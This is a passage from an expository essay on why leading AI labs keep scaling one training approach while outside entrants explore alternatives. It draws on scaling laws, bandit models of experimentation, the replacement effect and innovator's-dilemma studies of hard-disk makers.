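# Exploration, exploitation and outside entrants in frontier AI research

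## How frontier models are built

A company can spend its research budget on exploitation, which means improving or enlarging an approach already known to work, or on exploration, which means trying an approach whose payoff is uncertain, partly to learn whether it works. In frontier AI research, the approach known to work is the one used by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train a very large neural network to predict text, train it further on tasks, and then repeat the process with more computing power. How attractive this is compared with an untested alternative depends on how the method works and what it costs.

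### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes into each token some information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones, and a small sub-network then processes the result. After dozens of layers, the transformer outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that govern these steps. A large model has many billions of them, and training sets their values.

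The first stage is pre-training. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the correct tokens higher probabilities. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model receives the first three words and is scored on the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one twentieth gives about 3.0, so lower is better. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that memorising the training text does not help.

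Post-training turns this raw predictor into something people can use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the parameters shift to make successful behaviour more likely. To train reasoning, developers pick tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and training makes chains that end in a right answer more likely. According to Raschka, pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits the RL stage with teaching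 models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much each stage contributes, because companies rarely publish their losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave the losses of the company's base models (models after pre-training only) back to GPT-3.5. He argued that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi noted that GPT-5.2's base model was barely better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5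 as the exception. According to Mint's *Explained*, a newspaper summary of Pachocki's post, Pachocki grants that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capabilities drastically without lowering the loss at all.

Pre-training then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, some seven times faster. The test set is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. If the curve is roughly right, the two stages alternated as the main source of OpenAI's progress, and "scaling" can mean enlarging either of them.

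The last term is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during inference. The model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so the computation needed grows with the length of the answers and the number of users. Reasoning models need a lot of computation because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer begins.

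### Compute, experiments and the final run

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers rate the speed of their chips in FLOP per second.

The compute of a pre-training run is approximately six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters, the common formula used in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). For each token and parameter, two operations go to making the prediction and four to working out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take 190 years, and 10,000 such chips would take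 about a week at full speed, though in practice they fall below it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The reported cost of a frontier model usually covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers train many smaller models to compare algorithms and mixtures of data. Some of these experiments have to be large, since a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. According to Epoch AI, experiments take most of the labs' compute spending, so the final run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. A company that copies a known method can avoid some of the cost of experiments, but seldom all of it.

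### The scaling law

Developers are willing to pay for ever larger runs because they can estimate beforehand what a larger run will achieve. The tool for this is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to compute, data and model size. For compute it takes this form:

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss on held-out text and C is the training compute in FLOP. L_min is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect predictor could not be sure that "chocolate" comes after "I really like". The rest of the loss, a·C^(−α), is the reducible error. The constant a scales this error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

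If α = 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 37%, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times as much. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If the loss is 1.0 and the floor is 0.6, the tenfold increase lowers the loss only to about 0.92.

Measured exponents depend on how researchers fit them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which established the method for language models, found an exponent of about 0.054 using a formula with no floor term. At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the whole loss by about 12%. Subtracting a floor before fitting generally gives a steeper exponent, so exponents from the two methods are not comparable.

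The formula is useful for forecasting because it becomes a straight line once one subtracts the floor and takes logarithms:

log(L − L_min) = log a − α·log C

A lab can train a series of small models, fit a line to their results and extend it to a run many times larger, but the trend may not continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. Two equations in the 2020 study contradict each other when extrapolated far beyond the model sizes it covered, and the point where this happens is very sensitive to the fitted exponents.

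Compute also has to be divided between a bigger model and more data. The 2020 study implied that with ten times the compute a developer should make the model about five times larger and roughly double the data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022 with a formula, set out in *Fast and Simplex* (2025), that has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

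L(N, D) = L_min + A·N^(−p) + B·D^(−q)

A, B, p and q are fitted constants. Minimising this loss for a fixed compute budget makes N and D each grow with roughly the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much data. The revision mattered because developers who followed the earlier advice were training models that were too large for their data, and could have trained better ones with the same compute.

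A better technique can thus stand in for compute. According to the studies that *Fast and Simplex* cites, most proposed improvements lower the error at a given amount of compute but leave the exponent unchanged. With α = 0.1, a technique that cut the constant a by 21% would lower the error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, describes improvements as letting a model reach the same capabilities with less computation, which makes them efficiency gains.

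A lower loss is useful in practice only if it makes a model more capable. According to Mint's summary, Pachocki thinks that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that smaller improvements will bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. Some older evidence from images supports the second claim. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that models kept getting better at classifying pictures as they grew, even at sizes where the loss had nearly stopped falling. Pachocki also reported that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test. At those losses, the models gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 47% and 44%, respectively. That three-point difference is small compared with a leap in mathematics,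 and thezvi doubts that the lower loss alone caused the leap, because so much else was improving at the same time.

### Kinds of developer

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' own announcements, reports that the three big American labs released flagship models within ten days of each other: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, several models in Google's Gemini 4 family, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers use these models through online services and cannot download them.

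A compute-poor lab has roughly a tenth or less of a frontier lab's compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI are examples. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two of them combined. A lab can leave the category by buying or renting more chips.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news comparison from November, names DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the open-weight model with the best balance of price and performance. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, but they also make closed ones, such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released the same month. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

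A neolab is a start-up funded mainly to research new AI approaches before it has a product. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab*, written by a firm that invests in such companies, traces the recent wave to Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. Newer ones include Discovery Loop, led by the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, which raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Another, Flapping Airplanes, wants to train and run models with less data and less compute, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that it raised $1 billion before it had anything on sale. The term is used loosely. Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Thinking Machines Lab, usually counted as a neolab, already offers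 a tool for customising models.

An outside entrant is any person or organisation that contributes a technique or a model without being one of the established, well-funded leaders. Outside entrants include compute-poor labs, neolabs and university groups.

The leaders have good reason to continue as they are, because the scaling law lets them estimate how much the next tenfold increase in compute will reduce a model's loss. The law also implies that each further reduction of the same proportion costs ten times as much as the last. A new technique might achieve the same reduction for very little, and an outside entrant might find it. Why do the richest firms, which can best afford to try something else, keep scaling up one approach? And can cheaper methods undercut their investment in it?

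## Exploration and exploitation as a choice between research bets

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by the organisation theorist James March, gave the two terms their standard meaning in management research. Exploration covers search, risk-taking, experimentation and discovery, while exploitation covers refinement, production, efficiency and execution. Every organisation needs some of each, and they compete for the same money and staff. A firm that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no great skill at any of them, and one that only exploits can permanently settle on a method that is worse than one it never tried.

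March's terms cover everything an organisation does, including how it trains new staff. For a research budget, the distinction is narrower and depends on how much the firm knows about the payoff when it commits the money. A lab that tunes its existing training routine is exploiting, while one that tries an unproven training method is exploring, even if the method is only meant to save compute.

The distinction between exploration and exploitation resembles two others. Incremental and radical innovation differ in how far the result departs from what came before. A training run ten times larger than the last can produce a much better model, but it is still exploitation if the lab could forecast the gain. A small change to the attention operation is incremental, but testing it is exploration if nobody knows what it will do. Basic and applied research differ in whether they aim at understanding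 or use. March notes that basic research tends to have less certain and more distant results than product development, so basic research is often exploration and applied research is often exploitation. But a start-up that spends its money on an untested product design is exploring through applied work, and academics who measure a known constant to one more decimal place are doing basic research that is exploitation.

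### Why firms drift towards the method they know

Firms learn how to divide their budgets partly from experience, which March argues is biased towards exploitation. A team that refines a working method soon sees clear results for itself. The results of exploration are often failures, and they may appear years later in another department or firm. A manager who rewards visible success will therefore move money towards exploitation, even if exploration would have been more valuable in the long run.

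The drift then reinforces itself, because practice makes the familiar method more rewarding. Suppose an established method yields 100 at full skill, and a firm with 90% of that skill earns 90. A better method could yield 150, but the firm has only 40% of the skill it needs, so a first attempt would earn 60. A sensible manager comparing 90 with 60 keeps the old method. The firm then gets better at it, which widens the gap between the two payoffs. Organisation theorists call this a competency trap, and it can happen without anyone in the firm being lazy or short-sighted.

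March also simulated how an organisation loses its variety of opinion. Fifty people held beliefs about 30 facts, and the organisation had its own official beliefs. Members gradually adopted the official beliefs, which in turn shifted towards those of the members who knew more. When members conformed quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because it could learn only from people who disagreed with it. When the facts changed over time and nobody left or joined, the organisation's knowledge rose at first and then decayed to the level of guessing. A steady intake of newcomers prevented the decay, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced. The simulation isn't evidence about any real firm, but it gives a reason why outsiders might contribute more than their skill or budget would suggest.

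### The bandit problem

March describes a tendency, but judging whether a firm explores too little requires a standard for the right amount. Economists take theirs from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull earns money and gives information about that machine. *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki's survey of the economic uses, defines exploration as trying each arm to find the best one and exploitation as playing the arm the gambler believes pays best.

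The statistician John Gittins found a simple solution for an important class of these problems. The gambler gives each uncertain option a score, now called its Gittins index, and always picks the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the score as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. Roughly, it is the smallest sure payment that would make the gambler give up the uncertain option.

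Their worked example is the Pandora's box puzzle. A player already has 10 from an open box, and two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The player may open both but keep only one prize. If she could open only one more box, she should choose A, which leaves her with 11 on average after the fee, against 10.6 for B. Because she can open both, she should start with B, which leaves her with 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with A. The index gives this order directly. It is 12 for A, because a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 more than 12 is worth exactly the fee of 1, and 13 for B, because a 1/5 chance of gaining 5 more than 13 is also worth 1.

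The player tries the long shot first because failure costs only the fee and the safer option is still available. The same reasoning favours exploration in research whenever a lab can return to its old method after a failed trial. But the calculation assumes that the player knows the odds and that the boxes are unrelated, whereas a lab has to guess the odds and may learn something from a failed project that bears on the next one.

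### A worked example

In a simple example, a lab's usual method, scaling, pays 10 in every period. A new approach would pay 30 a period if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The lab gives it a 0.1 chance of working, and trying it for one period shows whether it does. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the lab multiplies a payment by a discount factor δ for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 10 due next period is worth 9 now.

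If the lab scales for ever, it earns 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to

10/(1 − δ)

If it tries the new approach, it earns 0.1 × 30 = 3 on average in the first period. After that it knows. One time in ten it goes on earning 30, and nine times in ten it returns to scaling and earns 10, an average of 12 a period. The trial is therefore worth

3 + 12δ/(1 − δ)

Trying lowers the lab's payoff by 7 at the start and raises it by 2 in every later period, so it is worthwhile only if 2δ/(1 − δ) is more than 7. This requires δ to be above 7/9, or about 0.78. If a period is a year, a lab that requires an annual return of more than about 29% should keep scaling.

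The new approach earns 3 on average against 10 for scaling, but a patient lab should still try it because it can stop if the approach fails. If the lab had to commit for good, the new approach would never be worth choosing. The Gittins index of the new approach, which accounts for the option to stop, is 3/(1 − 0.9δ), or 15.8 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. At that discount factor, a lab should run the trial if its present method earns less than 15.8 a period, but not if it earns more. A start-up that earns nothing should always run the trial if it can pay for it. This difference is related to what economists call the replacement effect.

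The answer is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If the chance of success is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The length of the trial also matters, because δ covers one whole trial. If a lab's discount factor is 0.9 a year, a one-year trial clears the threshold but a three-year trial does not, because δ is then 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The lab has less reason to run the trial if rivals can copy a success. Copying a research result can be much easier than getting it, since knowing that something works is itself valuable. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) quotes two historians of the transistor who thought that by the end of 1947 some twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. Suppose that a success in the example still yields 30 during the trial but only 15 afterwards. The average after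 the trial falls from 12 to 10.5, so the lab still gives up 7 at the start but gains only 0.5 in each later period. The threshold rises to about 0.93. With one-year periods, the lab will run the trial only if it is content with a return of about 7% a year.

A lead over the copiers restores some of a lab's incentive to explore. With δ = 0.9, the trial becomes worthwhile again if the lab can keep a success to itself for two more periods after the trial. Secrecy and speed therefore affect how much a lab explores as well as how much it earns.

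If the 15 that the lab loses to copying goes to its customers as lower prices, society still gains 30 from a success, and its threshold is still 0.78. For any discount factor between 0.78 and 0.93, the trial is worth running for society but not for the lab that would have to pay for it. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, cite a 2013 estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the firms that make them. That estimate covers all kinds of research and development, so we cannot tell from it whether exploration is more underfunded than exploitation.

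### Waiting for somebody else to try

Copying also gives each lab a reason to let another go first. Here are the average payoffs in the example:

| The lab's choice | First period | Each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep scaling, and nobody tries the new approach | 10 | 10 |
| Try the new approach and keep a success to itself | 3 | 12 |
| Try the new approach, and rivals copy a success | 3 | 10.5 |
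| Keep scaling while a rival tries, then copy a success | 10 | 10.5 |

A lab that waits while a rival runs the trial earns 7 more than a lab that runs it, whatever the discount factor. Every lab would like the trial to happen and somebody else to pay for it, which economists call free-riding. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem to several players who can see each other's results. What one player learns is then a public good, so each player experiments too little.

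Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) showed in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that part of the problem remains even when copiers take none of the profit. In their model, one player's success takes nothing away from the others. Each player divides its effort between a safe option and a risky one. Successes arrive at random times if the risky option is good, and never if it is bad. The first success proves that the option is good, and everyone switches to it. Until then, each month without a success makes everyone a little more pessimistic, and once they are pessimistic enough, they give up.

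Their formulas show how much research is lost when labs act separately. This example keeps the payoffs of 10 and 30, discounts at 10% a year, and assumes that a lab working full time on a good approach succeeds once every two years on average. A lab on its own should give up once it puts the chance that the approach is good below 7.7%. Five cooperating labs should carry on until the chance is 1.9%, because a success would benefit all five. Five labs that act separately and all follow the same strategy give up at 7.7%, just as one lab would. If the labs start out believing the chance is 10%, the five separate labs together do about seven months of one lab's work before they stop, while the cooperating labs do three and a half years' worth. If the approach is good, the separate labs discover this 25% of the time and the cooperating labs 83% of the time.

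Other equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own, do better. Players who take turns experimenting learn faster, and if they switch roles often enough, they come close to the efficient amount of experimenting, though still too slowly. Players also have a reason to experiment more, which Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect. A player's results today may persuade others to experiment tomorrow, and she can learn from what they find. The effect disappears in the model of Keller and colleagues because one success settles the question, so others have nothing useful left to discover. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), the effect requires that the others' later experiments be valuable to the player who went first. In AI research they often seem to be, since a promising result on a small model still needs tests at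 larger sizes, and a lab that publishes such a result may get other people to run those tests.

All of these models assume that everyone can see everyone's results. Frontier labs publish little, so free-riding on their failures is hard. *The Role Of Information In Innovation And Competition* models two firms and two lines of research. In the model, a firm benefits when its competitor works in the wrong direction, so it keeps quiet about dead ends and the competitor wastes time on them too. Successes are harder to hide, because a company has to sell them. For example, other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one in 2024.

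### Why rivals choose the same project

Even labs that explore may all choose the same approach. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, which they split if both succeed. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently. Labs that choose the same approach succeed or fail together. If both choose A, each expects 25. A lab that moves to B expects only 22.5, so it stays with A. Moving would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 50% to 65%, but most of the benefit would go to other people.

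Dasgupta and Maskin proved a more general version. Two research teams pick projects along a line, and projects close together tend to succeed or fail together. Society gets the better of the two results, since it has little use for a second-best method, and the team with the better result takes the whole reward. The teams choose projects that are too alike. This result depends on the assumption that unusual projects cost more than conventional ones. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects as such. A lab would choose an unusual project if it cost no more and was as likely to work, because the lab would less often have to share the prize. The crowding argument is therefore most relevant to AI if alternatives to scaling are more expensive or less likely to work than scaling. Most people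 in the field believe they are.

Crowding can also happen across different problems. In the model of Hopenhayn and Squintani, too many researchers choose the "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return per researcher, for two reasons. First, a researcher who joins a crowded problem gets an average share of the expected reward but adds less than that by raising the chance of solving it, so the rest comes out of her colleagues' shares. Second, a researcher who leaves a good problem helps preserve it for later, but she shares the benefit with the others. In one of their examples, two researchers share that benefit equally. They have two rounds and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In a given round, one researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. Over the two rounds, the pair produces 2.55 on average if they split up at first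 and 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. But each expects 1.25 from joining the other on the valuable problem and 0.90 from leaving it, so neither leaves.

The loss in that example is about 2%. Under an assumed spread of rewards, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that crowding within a single round causes a loss of up to about 20%, and they think the losses that build up over time could be far larger. These are rough estimates, and nobody has calculated them for AI. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that a hot problem may not be important, and can be a series of small improvements in an area where improvements come easily. That is a fair description of work on a method with a reliable scaling law. Similarly, Mandler (2011) found that scientists who each choose the project with the highest expected value can prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines of research that would eventually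 produce more.

Theory does not always predict too little exploration, because a winner-takes-all race can lead firms to take too much risk. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a rival's result will fall between 4 and 5, and a firm can choose a project with the same range or one with a range of 3 to 6. Both projects have the same average, but a third of the time the wider one beats anything the rival could produce. Provided that very good results are not too rare, each firm has a reason to gamble in this way, and firms take more risk than is best for society. March argued that with one rival, only a firm's average performance matters, but as the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and firms that are behind will accept a lower average for a better chance of coming first. This is one reason to expect more exploration from the many smaller developers than from the few leaders.

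The effect of competition is also in dispute. According to *The road not taken*, more intense competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects with less duplication. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find biases in both directions, because firms race towards easy projects of low value but also take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the benefit. So the number of competing labs is not enough to conclude that they explore too little. That also depends on how fast successes spread and how much more the alternatives cost.

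### When scaling was the untested approach

Because the definitions depend on what a firm knows when it spends the money, an activity can move from one category to the other, as enlarging language models did. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, larger models had done better so far, but developers had no established formula for how much a model a hundred times larger would gain, and the improvement might have levelled off. There was also hardly any market for a general-purpose text generator, so even a good result might not have earned the money back. A company that put a large part of its budget into a much bigger model was making an exploratory bet, in the same sense as a start-up that tries to replace the transformer today.

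After the scaling-law study of January 2020, OpenAI could estimate what a very large run would achieve before paying for it. That May, it described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In bandit terms, the small models in the study were the trial, and they were very cheap compared with the model whose performance they helped to predict. Most untested approaches don't offer such a cheap trial, because no one has yet fitted a curve that connects their results on small models to their results on large ones.

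OpenAI also published the result, so competitors could use it without having paid for the experiments. The bandit models predict too little experimentation in this situation, but OpenAI ran the experiments anyway. It may have expected to keep a lead long enough to profit, or it may have valued the research for reasons other than profit. Both explanations are consistent with the models, and one case is not enough to decide between them.

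Even after 2020, the formula could forecast a model's loss but not which tasks the model would be able to do. A large run can thus be exploitation with respect to loss and still be partly exploration of the model's abilities. How much of each depends on who is running it. A lab with years of private measurements can forecast its next run fairly well, while a newcomer training a model of the same size for the first time is taking a much bigger gamble.

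## Why a leading firm may invest less in a new approach than an entrant

A lab that earns good money from its present method has more to lose by changing it than a start-up that earns nothing. In the bandit example, that difference alone could make a trial worthwhile for the start-up but not for the lab. But the example left out the possibility that an outsider innovates and takes the lab's customers. Economists have argued about this case since the 1960s, and their answers depend on how certain the research is, how soon a rival might succeed and how long profits last.

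### Replacing one's own profits

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist's incentive to innovate with that of an inventor who has no existing business. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from its present product, and an innovation would bring 130 a year to whoever controls it. The firm gains only 30 by innovating, because the new profit replaces the old, while an entrant gains the full 130. If the research cost the equivalent of 50 a year, the entrant would pay for it and the firm would not. Economists call this the replacement effect. They also call it cannibalisation when a firm's new product takes sales from its old one.

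Arrow studied inventions that lower production costs. For example, suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. An invention that cuts the cost to 50 raises the monopolist's profit to 625, a gain of 225. In a competitive industry, where the price is 60 and customers buy 40 units, an outside inventor could license the same invention for 10 a unit and collect 400. If the invention cuts the cost to 20 instead, the monopolist gains 1,200 and the outside inventor collects 1,600.

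As the invention gets larger, the difference between the two incentives grows from 175 to 400, while their ratio falls from about 1.8 to 1.3. Arrow proved that both patterns hold generally. The replacement effect therefore discourages small improvements proportionally more than big ones, so it does not explain why a leading firm would prefer small improvements.

Arrow's monopolist is also the only firm that can invent. He classed a temporary monopoly, which other firms can end with their own innovations, as closer to competition. No frontier lab is a monopolist in his sense, because several compete to sell the most capable model.

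Arrow's ranking can also change when the innovation is a new product. An outsider selling the new product has to compete with the firm that still sells the old one, whereas a monopolist sets both prices. In the model of *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist has a greater incentive to innovate than such an outsider if and only if the new product is higher in quality than the old one. New AI models are usually higher in quality than the old ones, so Arrow's ranking may not apply to AI, even for a lab with no rivals.

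### Getting there first

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm earns with the research minus the profit it earns without it. Arrow's monopolist earns 100 without it. Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a firm facing a possible entrant cannot assume it will keep earning that 100. Suppose an entrant with the innovation would earn 60 and leave the incumbent with 40. If the incumbent innovates first, it earns 130 instead of 40, so the innovation is worth 90 to the incumbent and only 60 to the entrant. The incumbent will outbid the entrant whenever one firm alone earns more than two competing firms earn together, here 130 against 100. This is usually true because competition lowers prices.

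Bidding is a poor description of most research, however. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that invention is deterministic, so a firm that spends enough is sure to succeed by a given date. In such races, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small advantage allows the leading firm to act as a monopolist and still pre-empt its rival. A large training run is fairly close to deterministic, since the scaling law forecasts its loss, but the search for a new method is not.

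Pre-emption also requires that being first keeps others out. A patent can do that, but AI techniques spread quickly, as reasoning models did, so the first lab often gains a lead rather than a monopoly. Pre-emption further requires that the winner be unable to sell the invention. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting never occurs. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but it could be either the entrant or the incumbent. In AI, an established lab that can buy a successful start-up has less reason to do the start-up's research first.

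Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reversed Gilbert and Newbery's result by treating invention as uncertain, an argument she first published in 1983. In her model, the incumbent invests less than the entrant and wins less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds, and extra spending makes success likely to come sooner. If the incumbent succeeds a year earlier, it loses a year of that profit, whereas the entrant has no old profit to lose.

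The same figures show when each argument is stronger. Assume that money is worth 10% a year and that a rival succeeds at an average rate of h times a year. An incumbent that does no research can expect

(100 + h × L)/(0.1 + h)

where L is the value of whatever business it keeps after the rival's success. L is 0 if the winner takes the whole market, and 400 if the incumbent keeps 40 a year for ever. If the incumbent succeeds today, it has 130 a year for ever, worth 1,300. Its gain is the difference:

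| Average wait until the rival succeeds | Incumbent's gain if the winner takes the whole market | Incumbent's gain if a successful rival would leave it 40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rival never succeeds | 300 | 300 |
| 10 years | 800 | 600 |
| 2 years | 1,133 | 800 |
| 6 months | 1,252 | 871 |
| *Entrant's gain, for comparison* | 1,300 | 600 |

The top row is Arrow's case, and the bottom of the right-hand column approaches Gilbert and Newbery's, in which the gain is 90 a year, or 900. When the winner takes the whole market, the incumbent always gains less than the entrant, as Reinganum found, but the difference becomes small when a rival is close. When a successful rival would take just part of the market, the incumbent gains less than the entrant only if that rival is more than ten years away, and few people expect a frontier lab to go that long without a serious challenge. The calculation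 is simpler than Reinganum's model, in which both firms choose how much to spend, but it suggests that the replacement effect is important only when the incumbent's profits are secure.

An incumbent can also wait and switch to the new technology once an entrant has shown that it works. In the model of *Disruptive Timing*, the entrant chooses its timing with this in mind, which can delay or prevent the incumbent's switch. A start-up with a promising training method might have similar reasons to keep quiet about the method until it has built up some skill.

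### Customers and habits

None of these models allows for a firm that sees the right investment and still fails to make it. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to explain such failures with the history of hard-disk drives, an industry he chose because its product generations follow each other quickly. Drives shrank from 14 inches in diameter to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and many of the leading makers of one size did badly in the next. Christensen attributed this to good management, because the leaders listened to their best customers, who wanted more storage and at first had no use for a small drive that held less. Entrants sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved the drives, and then took the leaders' customers.

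This argument is weaker for a new training method. A computer maker had to redesign its machine to use a smaller drive, but people who use an AI model through an online service see only its answers and price. If a lab replaced the transformer with something better, its customers might not notice, so they would have no reason to oppose the change. Christensen's account fits cheap models better. A small model that is worse at hard tasks but costs far less appeals first to customers whom a leading lab may not care much about, and it can then improve.

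In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark proposed a different explanation, based on what a firm knows how to make. They argued that some innovations leave a product's parts mostly unchanged but alter how the parts fit together. An established firm has built its departments, routines and sense of which problems deserve attention around the old arrangement, so it can be slow to see that the arrangement has changed.

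Their main example was the machines that print circuits onto chips. *The Other Disruption* (2017) reports that the industry went through four waves of this kind of change while prices stayed stable, which does not fit the pattern of cheap products entering at the low end of the market. Established firms spent more than entrants on incremental improvements, as standard economic theory predicts. They also worked on the radically new designs, but their research on those was much less productive than the entrants'.

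This distinction matters for AI because a leading lab could have a large budget for exploration and still explore poorly. If Henderson and Clark are right, a lab organised around pre-training, post-training and inference may have trouble with a technique that changes how those stages relate. Reasoning models are at least one counterexample. They moved much of the work from pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference, and OpenAI, an established leader, released the first one.

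### What hard-disk makers did

Economists can seldom separate these explanations because all of them predict that incumbents will be late to adopt a new technology. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to do so with data on hard-disk makers from 1981 to 1998. He focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both sizes were used in desktop computers and competed directly. An established firm that sold a 3.5-inch drive could therefore lose a sale of its own older drives.

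In a 2013 working paper, Igami reported that, across all the generations of drive, only about half of the major incumbents adopted the next one, and those that did were about two years later than the entrants. For the change to 3.5 inches, he first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. He then estimated the makers' production costs and calculated the profit each firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, using a model in which firms look ahead and anticipate what their rivals will do, he estimated the adoption costs that best explained when each firm adopted the new drive, entered the industry or left.

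With the model fitted, he could remove one motive at a time and run the history again. He measured the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference in the share that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period:

| Simulation in the working paper | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the effect on their old drives | 5.3 |
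| Firms ignore the chance to pre-empt rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

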